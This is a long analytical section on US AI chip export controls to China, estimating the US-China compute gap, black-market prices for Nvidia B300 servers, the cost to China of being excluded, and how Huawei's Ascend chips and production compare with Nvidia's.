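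The other scenarios vary how many chips go to China and whether manufacturers can produce extra chips to meet Chinese demand. If they can't, each chip sold to China is one fewer for everyone else.

| Chips reaching China in 2026 | US advantage if output can grow | US advantage if output is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 31 |
| Smuggled chips only, 4% of planned US output | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| B30As equal to 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
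| B30As equal to 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Large sales by all US chip companies | 1.6 | China ahead by 1.1 |

The advantage changes so much because China's own production is small. Smuggling on the assumed scale would bring in 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than Chinese companies make. The 31-fold advantage poorly describes the present because it leaves out smuggling, which is known to occur, and rented chips.

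IFP's production figures are now out of date for both the US and China. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, compared with IFP's figure of 16 million, and expects Huawei to produce 880,000. IFP assumes that Nvidia makes 63% of American AI compute and that other Chinese companies add half as much as Huawei. With Epoch AI's figures and these assumptions, the US would have about 21 times as much compute as China without exports or smuggling.

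The US government decided to sell China the H200 instead. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, considers what would happen if Nvidia exported 3 million of them in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so the first year's exports alone would exceed everything in ChinaTalk's count. McGuire calculates that China could not produce that much computing power itself in a single year until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the first year's chips equally, each could build a data centre almost three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus, the largest in operation when he wrote.

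### What the US licensed and what arrived

Nothing like this has happened so far. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records for December 2025 to May 2026. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that BIS approved 879,000 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips for Chinese companies, which had applied for 3.4 million. BIS approved 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. King cited reports of a limit of 75,000 H200s per customer. Tencent's total is twice that, perhaps because it applied for chips from both suppliers.

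*U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the records carry the note "Approved, not shipped". By May about ten companies had permission to buy H200s and none had received any. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" up to then, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) gives a similar account. Nvidia has since said that it no longer ships H200s to China.

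One forecast for 2026 was that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents, or 1.2 million H100e, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000 B300-equivalents. Legal H200s were to provide about 60% of the total, or some 730,000 chips, and Huawei about 25%. By May the United States had licensed more than 730,000 H200s, but hardly any had arrived. Without the H200s, the forecast drops to 128,000 B300-equivalents, which is below the 90% range.

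The forecast also used a much lower figure for Huawei's production than Epoch AI's current estimate. With Epoch AI's figure and no H200s, the year's total comes to about 280,000 B300-equivalents. So China may acquire nearly as much compute as the forecast predicted, but most of it would come from domestic chips with slower memory and less mature software.

The missing H200s also make the cost of exclusion harder to estimate. When Washington would sell chips but Beijing keeps them out, China would not avoid that loss by joining a coalition. Unless the two governments explain each refused delivery, an observer can't tell from the number of chips in China how many US export controls kept out.

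### How much of the gap would remain with free access

American companies would have more compute than Chinese ones even if the United States sold its chips freely, because they spend far more on data centres. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much as their Chinese competitors, and that Goldman Sachs expects the ratio to reach nine by 2027. If Chinese companies spent a seventh as much as American ones and paid the same prices, they would acquire about a seventh as much compute, so the controls would account only for the difference between a sevenfold American lead in compute and the present one.

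McGuire disagrees, arguing that Chinese companies invest so little mainly because they can't buy the chips that would fill their data centres. DeepSeek has repeatedly described access to compute as its biggest constraint. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, an account of a tour of Chinese AI companies, also concludes that shortages are holding them back, and it cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. The licence applications support McGuire because Chinese companies asked for 3.4 million chips in six months, more than their entire stock by ChinaTalk's count.

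Such applications may exaggerate demand. A company that expects to receive only part of what it requests has a reason to ask for more, and applying costs little compared with buying. Chinese demand has also been weak before. In 2024 many companies stopped training their own large models and left chips idle, though ChinaTalk reported a forecast at the time that the surplus would end by mid-2025.

Sales before the controls provide another guide. China then accounted for 26% of Nvidia's revenue according to IFP, and 20 to 25% according to McGuire. But American companies had not yet begun their enormous spending on AI data centres, and it is uncertain whether Chinese companies would have kept up with it.

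IFP's figures for 2026 allow a comparison of these views. If chips are smuggled into China but none are legally exported there, China acquires 443,000 B300-equivalents and the United States 5.17 million, a gap of about 4.7 million. The next table shows what free access would change under three assumptions, provided that manufacturers can meet the extra demand and legal purchases replace smuggling.

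| Assumption about free access | China acquires in 2026 (B300-equivalents) | US advantage | Share of the gap due to the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese spending stays at a seventh of American spending | 740,000 | 7 | 6% |
| Companies buy all 3.4 million chips they applied for | 1.06 million | 4.9 | 13% |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.3 million | 4.0 | 18% |

Under all three assumptions, more than four-fifths of the gap would remain. Using the gap with the United States to measure China's loss would therefore exaggerate the loss several times over. But the loss is large compared with what China acquires now. Free access would multiply its yearly supply by 1.7 under the first assumption and by 2.9 under the third.

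The first case probably understates the effect of free access, because it assumes the controls have not affected Chinese investment. The third case requires Chinese companies to find the money, electricity and customers for nearly three times as many chips. ChinaTalk's guess that Chinese businesses use AI services at about 40% of the American level suggests that customers would not be the main obstacle, but few companies publish the figures needed to check that guess.

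These numbers cover only chips that Chinese companies acquire for themselves. If those companies could buy chips freely, they would rent less computing power abroad, so their total would grow by less than the amount they bought. If the November rule ends most of those rentals, newly bought chips would first have to replace the lost computing power, and the value of access would rise by about that amount.

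## Market prices: what buyers in China pay for restricted chips

Counts show roughly how many chips China lacks, but not what those chips would have been worth to it. Black-market prices help to estimate that value, because Chinese companies that want restricted chips badly enough can still buy some.

### What a price premium measures

Suppose a chip costs $100,000 outside China, and smugglers bring in only enough chips to supply the Chinese companies willing to pay $300,000 or more. Competition between buyers then pushes the price to about $300,000. A company that expects to earn $250,000 from a chip goes without, though it would have paid the foreign price. The last buyer values the chip at about $300,000, so one more chip at the foreign price would make China about $200,000 better off. That difference is the price premium, and it measures the value of access at the margin, meaning for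 one additional chip.

In terms of the joining condition, the premium is the slope of V at C0, the compute a state holds without access. Multiplying the premium by the number of chips China lacks would overstate the total loss, because each additional chip would go to a less valuable use than the one before, until every company willing to pay the foreign price had what it wanted.

In other ways the premium understates what the state loses. Nvidia does not repair smuggled servers, and their owners risk American sanctions, so a buyer who pays $300,000 for a smuggled chip would pay more for a legal one. Companies also bid according to what they expect to earn. The government may see a military or political advantage in having more chips than a rival, but this affects the price only if it buys chips itself or subsidises companies that buy them.

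### The price of a B300 server since late 2025

The best-documented price is for a server with eight Nvidia B300s, which are among the company's most advanced chips. Pan, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters on 30 April 2026 that the price had risen from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to about 7 million. According to Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, the Financial Times found in June that it had passed 8 million.

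Later figures for B300 servers come mostly from Shenzhen, the centre of the trade. *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), reports quotes of over 15 million yuan in September and over 17 million on 10 October. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that sellers in Shenzhen asked Washington Post reporters for $3 million to $3.4 million in late November. According to Freedom Bunker, a website that republishes market commentary, three resellers told the South China Morning Post that the price had stayed around 22 million yuan for several weeks.

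| Date | Price in China (million yuan) | In dollars, at 6.8 yuan | Multiple of US price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 | $0.6 million | 1.2 | Reuters |
| April 2026 | about 7 | $1.0 million | 1.9 | Reuters |
| June 2026 | over 8 | $1.2 million | 2.1 | Financial Times |
| September 2026 | over 15 | $2.2 million | 4.0 | Caijing |
| 10 October 2026 | over 17 | $2.5 million | 4.5 | Caijing |
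| Late November 2026 | 20 to 23 | $3.0 to 3.4 million | 5.5 to 6.2 | Washington Post, South China Morning Post |

The multiples use the American prices that Reuters reported, $500,000 for late 2025 and $550,000 from April onwards.

In late 2025 the premium on a B300 in China was only about 18%, although exporting one there was just as illegal as it was a year later. Earlier premiums were also modest. Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China* describes sales in 2025 at 50% above American prices. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cites a 2024 Financial Times finding that a server of eight A100s rented for $6 an hour in China and about $10 in the United States. Many Chinese companies had idle chips at the time, and smugglers supplied more. A ban adds little to the price buyers pay when they can evade it cheaply and don't need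 many chips.

In 2026, four sources told Reuters that supply had dried up after US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro in March. Demand grew at the same time. The Reuters story, carried by The Standard of Hong Kong, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chinese models' share of the world's AI usage, measured in tokens, rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March.

The shortage extends to old hardware. The Financial Times found that a server built around the A100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2020, cost about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 and as much as 600,000 by June, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that can run AI models, went from 50,000 to as much as 130,000 yuan in about half a year. Computer hardware normally loses value quickly as better products appear, so the rise in A100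 server prices suggests that many Chinese buyers were short of any usable compute, not just the newest models.

Rents rose too. In April, Reuters reported that one-year contracts for a B300 server cost up to 190,000 yuan a month, or about $4.80 per chip per hour. By June, the Financial Times found that rents in China matched or exceeded those in the United States.

### Which American price to compare with

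The premium also depends on the same server's US price, and reported figures vary widely. The Financial Times put the price of the DGX B300, Nvidia's own-brand version, at nearly $400,000. Reuters reported $550,000, and the Washington Post $500,000 to $600,000. The South China Morning Post used third-party listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million, depending on which company built the server.

The Chinese price in late November was five to six times the American price by the Washington Post's figures, but only 2.5 to 4 times by the South China Morning Post's. The premium in dollars varies less with the source, from about $225,000 a chip, using the most expensive American listing, to about $360,000, using the Washington Post's highest Chinese quote and lowest American price. Estimating a national cost also requires the premium in dollars.

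Ideally the comparison would use the price Chinese companies would pay if they could buy legally. Alibaba or Tencent would order thousands of servers and could probably negotiate a price close to the lower figures. A small company would still have to buy from a reseller, so the listings are a better guide to what it would pay.

The higher figures may also be closer to current prices. Reuters' $550,000 figure dates from April, and demand for AI chips has exceeded supply worldwide. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. When a manufacturer's order book is full, its official price can be well below what buyers pay for a server that is available now. Comparing a Chinese seller's price for immediate delivery with such an official price overstates the effect of the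 export controls, because part of the difference comes from the worldwide shortage.

The American price is likely to go up again. The Chinese news agency 财联社, summarizing foreign reports in *英伟达，服务器被曝涨价* (2026), says server makers have told large customers that many Nvidia systems shipped from early 2027 will cost over 15% more because of expensive memory. If Chinese prices stayed the same, the premium would shrink without any change in policy.

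### How far to trust the quotes

Almost all these figures are asking prices from traders, some of whom have nothing to sell. Caijing followed a broker who flew from Nanjing to Shenzhen to get closer to the supply. On his third day, he saw an online tip that owners of B300s were staying at a particular hotel. He found 40 or 50 people there, all brokers like him, and after two months he had not completed a deal. The New York Post found servers offered for $3 million or more on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, but could not verify the listings, according to Hindustan Times. People who knew the trade warned the Post that many sellers were middlemen or scammers.

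The reported prices are fairly consistent. Caijing's figures fall between those of the Financial Times and the Washington Post, and *B300半年涨三倍*, an early August article in the Chinese trade outlet 雷峰网, reported that the B300's price had tripled in half a year. But their agreement is weaker evidence than usual, because brokers in this market pass the same offers to each other, and a reporter who asks five of them may hear the same quote five times.

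A bank loan provides better evidence. According to Freedom Bunker, Bloomberg found that a Shanghai company had pledged a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips as security for a $14 million loan, or $194,000 per chip. Earlier in the year, a rack of the slightly older GB200 cost $2.8 million to $3.4 million, according to 财联社, so the bank lent at least four times the price of a similar rack. Banks do not normally lend more than they think they can recover, but this one may also have relied on the company's other assets or income.

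Judging by rents, though, the late November quotes are probably higher than what most Chinese companies would pay to use a chip. At Reuters' figures for April, rent would cover the price of a 7 million yuan server in about three years. To recover 22 million yuan in the same time, the owner would need about 600,000 yuan a month, or $15 per chip per hour, roughly twice the $7.19 an hour that a B300 rented for outside China in late November. If Chinese rents are still anywhere near foreign ones, recovering the money would take six years or more, probably longer than the chips will stay useful. A buyer at that price either can't find anything to rent or expects to resell the server for even more. One Shenzhen reseller told the South China Morning Post that he had long been out of B300s both to sell and to rent.

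The largest companies may not be paying black-market prices. Reuters' sources said that many technology companies avoid having Nvidia hardware on their books for fear of sanctions, and the biggest have rented chips abroad. The black market therefore mainly serves smaller companies and data centre operators. Its prices reflect the needs of a few desperate buyers, so they may be a poor guide to the value of hundreds of thousands of additional chips.

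China's own import restrictions cause part of the premium. The United States approved sales of the H200, but Chinese customs blocked deliveries, and some companies considered buying the chips on the black market instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. Reuters' sources said that uncertainty about the H200 had also raised the price of the B300. Beijing could lower the B300 premium by letting the H200 in, without joining any agreement.

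### The November 2026 rule as a natural experiment

BIS's rule on remote access made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad but did not directly change how many chips were for sale inside China. If those companies valued the rented chips, demand should have shifted to China, lowering chip prices abroad and raising them in China. Economists can use the rule to test what the prices mean because it is a natural experiment, an outside decision that affects two groups differently and so lets them be compared.

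Prices abroad fell, as expected. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) summarises a CNBC report that sellers offered an unusually large number of Nvidia chips, including thousands of B300s, after BIS announced the rule on 16 November. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the increase to the rule, and one seller had told his company that the rule was the reason. Two other people said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* cites an index by the firm Liquid Compute, which shows that the price of renting a B300 fell about 7%, from $7.72 an hour in late October to $7.19 on 24 November.

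One reseller told the South China Morning Post that rents for B300s in China had risen by nearly 10% since mid-November. Together, the two changes made renting a B300 in China about 18% more expensive relative to renting one abroad.

An effect on sale prices in China is harder to see. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported a black-market price of $2.8 million on 9 November, a week before the announcement. Quotes in late November were 7 to 21% higher, but resellers told the South China Morning Post that the price had been steady for several weeks, which leaves little time for a jump after 16 November. About four-fifths of the rise since late 2025 came by 9 November, so the rule can't explain most of the premium.

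Other events that month could also have raised Chinese prices:

- Nvidia set a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers on partners that rent out its chips abroad, which Downing reported before the rule.
- The US government blacklisted Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation for diverting chips.
- Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

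Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November amid questions about diverted chips, and the board reinstated him on 23 November.

The halt in shipments and the blacklisting would both make smuggling harder, so Chinese prices might have risen even without the rule. Neither explains why rents fell abroad, since fewer deliveries to Southeast Asia should have pushed rents up there. The fall abroad is therefore better evidence than the rise in China that the rule took customers away from foreign data centres. But the index covers three weeks before the announcement, so some of the decline may have come then.

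The surplus abroad seems to be regional. Freedom Bunker cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that Chinese customers account for 15 to 25% of data centre demand in Southeast Asia, and a report that rents on some multi-year contracts had dropped by 30 to 40% within weeks. But it also says the rental indices on Bloomberg's terminals had not fallen. Worldwide demand was apparently strong enough to absorb most of what Chinese customers gave up.

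The full effect will take longer to appear, because many existing data centres can keep serving their Chinese customers until the licence deadline in February 2027. One trader, who would gain if buyers believed him, told the New York Post that the servers already on their way would run out in two or three months. He predicted a price of $4.5 million, according to 世界新聞網's *中國網紅秀Nvidia禁售伺服器 喊價300萬元 比美國貴5倍*. Prices could also fall, because the rule left unwanted B300s in a region that smugglers have used as a route to China, where each chip sells for over $200,000 more.

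### From a premium to a national cost

The premium can be used to estimate the cost to the whole country. Suppose the premium is $250,000 a chip, and Chinese companies buy 50,000 smuggled B300s in a year but would buy 300,000 more at the American price. The 300,000 figure is close to the extra supply China would gain from free access if its companies kept spending a seventh as much as American ones.

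The companies pay a markup of $250,000 on each of the 50,000 chips, or $12.5 billion in all. They also lose whatever they would have gained from the 300,000 chips they did not buy. The most valuable of these would have been worth almost $250,000 more than its American price, and the least valuable no more than that price. If demand is linear, meaning that the value falls by the same amount from each chip to the next, the average loss is half the premium:

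½ × $250,000 × 300,000 = $37.5 billion

Economists call this lost surplus. The two parts total $50 billion, about 0.25 per cent of China's GDP of roughly $20 trillion.

| Assumptions | Markup | Lost surplus | Total | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $12.5 billion | $37.5 billion | $50 billion | 0.25% |
| Premium of $360,000 | $18 billion | $54 billion | $72 billion | 0.36% |
| 860,000 chips forgone | $12.5 billion | $107.5 billion | $120 billion | 0.60% |
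| Demand of constant elasticity | $12.5 billion | $20 billion | $32 billion | 0.16% |

The third row uses the extra supply China would gain if it bought as large a share of Nvidia's output as it did before the controls. In the last row, the American price is $125,000 a chip, and each 1% increase in price reduces purchases by 1%. A few companies would then pay a great deal for chips while most would pay only a little above the American price, as the small size of the black market suggests. Lost surplus is the largest part of the total in every row. It depends on how many chips China forgoes and how demand varies with price, and neither can be inferred from a price alone.

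Only part of the markup is a loss to China. When a Shenzhen reseller buys a server for $1 million and sells it to a Chinese company for $3 million, the $2 million markup stays in the country. China as a whole loses only the part that goes to foreign smugglers and what the trade uses up in transport, shell companies and wasted effort, such as the two months the broker spent in Shenzhen without making a deal.

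A court case gives some idea of how much of the markup goes to foreigners. According to 世界新聞網, Taiwanese prosecutors allege that a group made about $21 million by sending 74 B300 servers to customers in China. That is about $35,000 a chip, a seventh of the premium in the example. If foreigners earned that much on all 50,000 chips, they would receive $1.8 billion, and up to $10.7 billion of the markup would be a transfer inside China. The national loss would then be closer to $39 billion, or 0.2% of GDP. The group may have sold its servers when prices were much lower, so foreign smugglers could now be taking more.

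Such transfers still matter to the companies that develop AI. A developer with a fixed budget gets fewer chips when part of the money goes to resellers, and its models may be worse as a result, even though GDP does not fall. The calculation leaves out this damage to China's strategic position.

The result also depends heavily on the date. In late 2025 the premium was about $11,000 a chip. With the same quantities, the cost would have been about $2 billion a year, and probably less, because few buyers would have gone without chips over such a small markup. Changes in smugglers' success and Chinese demand moved the estimate more than twentyfold in twelve months, so a government considering ten years of coalition obligations could not rely on either year's figure.

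## Engineering comparisons: how far Chinese chips fall short

A Chinese company that pays $400,000 for a smuggled Nvidia B300 could order Huawei's best AI chip for about a tenth of the price. How much it would lose by switching depends on how the two chips compare and whether Huawei can deliver. The same comparison matters for the exclusion cost, because China falls back on domestic chips when it can't get foreign ones.

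### Speed, memory and price

Epoch AI (2026) examined Huawei's plans up to 2030 and compared its Ascend 950 with the B300. At four-bit precision, the B300 can reach 13.5 PFLOPS, 6.75 times the Ascend 950's 2 PFLOPS. The gap in memory bandwidth is much smaller, with 8 terabytes a second for the B300 and 4 for the 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory.

Epoch AI priced the B300 at about $40,000 and assumed a price of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT, because Huawei had not published one. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar.

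That assumption was out of date within months. Mint's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported in September that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT. The German article *Huawei-Aktie* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says the price had risen about 60% in three months, so the June price was probably around $23,000, close to Epoch AI's guess.

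| Chip and price | Four-bit TFLOPS per dollar | Memory speed per dollar (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| B300 at $40,000 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Ascend 950DT at $20,000, as Epoch AI assumed | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Ascend 950DT at $37,000, the September quote | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Ascend 950PR at $12,000, the September price | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| B300 at $400,000, on the black market in November | 0.03 | 0.02 |

At $40,000, the B300 delivers about six times as much arithmetic and nearly twice as much memory speed per dollar as the 950DT at Huawei's new price. But Chinese companies can't buy a B300 for $40,000. Compared with a smuggled B300, the 950DT offers 1.6 times as much arithmetic and more than five times as much memory speed per dollar. The black-market price includes a share of the server's cost, but that explains only a small part of the difference. Companies that still buy smuggled B300s either can't get enough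 Ascend chips or want something that peak speeds don't measure, and there is evidence for both.

### Years of lag and energy use

The size of the gap depends on the number format. Blablová and Rahman (2025) compared chips at 16 bits in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* and found that Nvidia's B200 was three times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C. The gap between the best Western and Chinese chips was about tenfold in 2018, so they concluded that Chinese hardware was catching up on paper. But Nvidia's B300 is more than five times as fast at four bits as at 16, and the 910C has no comparable gain at lower precision. Four-bit numbers are very coarse and developers use them mostly for inference, so comparisons at four bits make Huawei look further behind in training than it is.

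Epoch AI puts the 950DT about four years behind Nvidia, because it has half the eight-bit speed of the H100 of 2022. The 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Ascend to come close to the B200 of late 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

The gap in speed can grow even if Chinese chips stay the same number of years behind. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, and McGuire estimated 17 times. Both compared Nvidia's next generation with the Ascend 950, because Huawei did not plan to release the 960 until the end of that year. In September 2026, Huawei moved the release of the 960DT, the version with faster memory, forward to the first quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026). If the 960DT is twice as fast as the 950, as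 Huawei promises, Nvidia's best chip will be about nine times as fast as Huawei's for most of 2027. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives the 960DT's memory speed as 9.6 terabytes a second, which is more than the B300's but less than half of the 22 that Nvidia plans for its Rubin chip. The 960DT figures are Huawei's targets, and nobody outside the company has tested them.

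Chinese chips also use more electricity for the same work. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, the 910C performs about 1.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100 and 2.1 trillion for the B300. Matching one B300 takes 3.3 of Huawei's chips, which draw about 2,300 watts, compared with 1,200 for the B300. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $800 for a year of continuous use, excluding cooling. That is 2% of the price of a B300, so energy use adds little to the cost of relying on Huawei.

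### The gap that the thresholds imply

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured the gap that American regulations would create by themselves. They compared the B300, the fastest chip Nvidia sold in the United States, with the fastest chip it could export to China. Under the 2025 rules, that was the H20, and the B300 had 23.6 times its total processing performance. Approval of the H200 cut the ratio to 3.54. The gap in performance per dollar fell from 5.16 times to 2.57 times.

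These ratios describe China's position only if it has no chips of its own, an assumption Del Sozzo and colleagues state. McGuire found that the best American chip of late 2025 was only about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, measured in the same unit, so Huawei had already closed most of the gap in arithmetic performance that the H20 limit implied. Treating the 23.6 figure as China's disadvantage would greatly overstate what China loses by being excluded.

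### Why training suffers more than inference

Two Ascend 950DTs can match the memory speed of one B300. Memory speed matters most in decode, when a model generates its answer. Prefill and training depend more on arithmetic, and it takes nearly seven 950DTs to match the B300's four-bit arithmetic speed.

Adding chips also causes fewer problems in inference than in training. An inference operator can divide chips into groups that serve different users, and a fault in one group doesn't affect the others. In a training run, slow links or a single faulty chip can delay thousands of chips. Blablová and Rahman report that Chinese chips have high defect rates and that large clusters use the chips' capacity poorly. The training runs Huawei had disclosed used several thousand chips, while leading developers elsewhere used up to hundreds of thousands.

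Chinese companies have divided their work accordingly. ByteDance and Tencent planned to keep their Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's for inference. In September 2026, The Straits Times reported that leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still trained largely on Nvidia chips.

### Lithography, yields, memory and software

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines. The Dutch firm ASML makes almost all of the most advanced ones and can't sell them to China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older machines and prints the finest patterns in several passes, which is slow and causes more errors. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold difference to last through 2030, because TSMC will keep improving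 too.

Huawei could make up for sparse transistors with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives an example. If 70% of phone chips with an area of 137 square millimetres work, the same density of defects leaves only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies usable. The working share, or yield, for a die of area A is

yield = 0.7^(A/137)

The formula gives a yield of 18% for the Ascend 910C, which has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and 35% for the 950, which has two of about 400. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer produces roughly three times as many good dies. In return, Huawei accepted a slower chip. The 70% is only an illustration, but Blablová and Rahman cite real yields below 50% for SMIC and about 90% for TSMC on comparable processes.

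Huawei previously avoided the problem by obtaining dies from TSMC. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that it had obtained more than 2.9 million in breach of American controls. They expected that stock to run out by mid-2026.

Memory is an even tighter limit. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in the month between the announcement of the 2024 controls and their enforcement. That was more than half of the stockpile that Huawei is now using up. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to mass-produce HBM. Huawei seems to have responded by giving the 950PR, its prefill chip, slower memory similar to that in phones, and saving HBM for the 950DT.

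Chinese chip designers also buy HBM on the grey market, where it typically costs several times the price outside China, according to Mint's sources. They pass this cost on to buyers, and it was a main reason for Huawei's price increases. The prices of Chinese-made chips therefore already include part of China's exclusion cost, and a comparison that takes those prices as given will leave that part out.

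Software widens the gap. Developers write programs for Nvidia chips with CUDA, which Nvidia has refined for more than fifteen years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much younger, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. Software can greatly affect speed. In a SemiAnalysis test cited by Epoch AI, the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. In DeepSeek's tests, Huawei's 910C reached 60% of the H100's performance, although its peak 16-bit speed is 76% of the H100's.

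The best-known case of these difficulties is DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues also reported that Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. Neither account explains whether the chips, the links between them or the software failed. Training on Chinese hardware is possible, since iFlytek reportedly trained a language model entirely on it in early 2024. But DeepSeek has some of China's best engineers and had the manufacturer's help, so for training in 2025, Chinese chips probably fell much further short in practice than their specifications suggest.

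### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026 is its median, and it adds up four sources of memory:

- 750,000 chips with slower memory, which Chinese factories could supply
- 430,000 with what remains of the foreign HBM
- 240,000 with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM

Only one chip in six therefore contains Chinese HBM. In H100-equivalents, the total is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, or at most 6% using the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges.

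Sales so far suggest that shipping 1.5 million Huawei AI chips in 2026 is plausible but difficult. The market research firm IDC counted 572,000 shipped in the first half of the year (Baptista and Pan, 2026, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*), so Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half.

Other forecasts have ranged from a few hundred thousand chips to several million.

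| Forecast | Huawei chips in 2025 | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department (all Chinese firms) | 200,000 | none given |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only in 2026 | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, if HBM were unlimited | 1.18 million | over 5 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

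The forecasts differ mainly over which part of the chip is scarce. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could make more than a million logic dies with a small part of its advanced capacity, but they expected far fewer finished chips because the dies are useless without memory, which was scarce. Quoting their die figure as a chip forecast overstates Huawei's output many times over.

Their low figure for 2026 now looks wrong as well. They left out slower memory because they considered it unsuitable for leading language models, and they expected the foreign HBM to be gone by the end of 2025. Slower memory and foreign HBM account for almost 1.2 million of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate.

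The 2025 figures suggest that pessimistic estimates of Chinese chip production can be too low. IDC counted 812,000 Huawei chips that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* (2026). That is four times the Commerce Department's figure for the whole country and matches McGuire's deliberately aggressive case. His conclusion about computing power still holds because Nvidia is so far ahead. Even in his high case, Huawei produces only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, compared with less than 3% and 1% in his median case.

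### Scenarios for 2028 and 2030

For later years, Epoch AI's main scenario estimates what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. It uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 30,000 at the end of 2026. In this scenario, Huawei's share of this memory falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

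| Scenario | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's 2028 output |
|---|---|---|
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | 1% |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | about 11 million | 11% |
| 2030, very rapid growth of Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18% |

If Huawei relies on Chinese HBM alone, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power, so its total computing power is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028, Nvidia's advantage in memory falls to 11 times, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte rises to 9 times, so the total gap is still about 100 times. More Chinese memory will therefore help Huawei less than the growth in memory alone suggests. The gap is smaller for work that depends on memory speed, where Huawei's output reaches 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028.

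Epoch AI calls the smuggling scenario implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion. The 2030 scenario assumes that China can process 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. It also depends on a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published. If Nvidia's output keeps growing after 2028, Huawei's share in 2030 will be smaller than the table shows.

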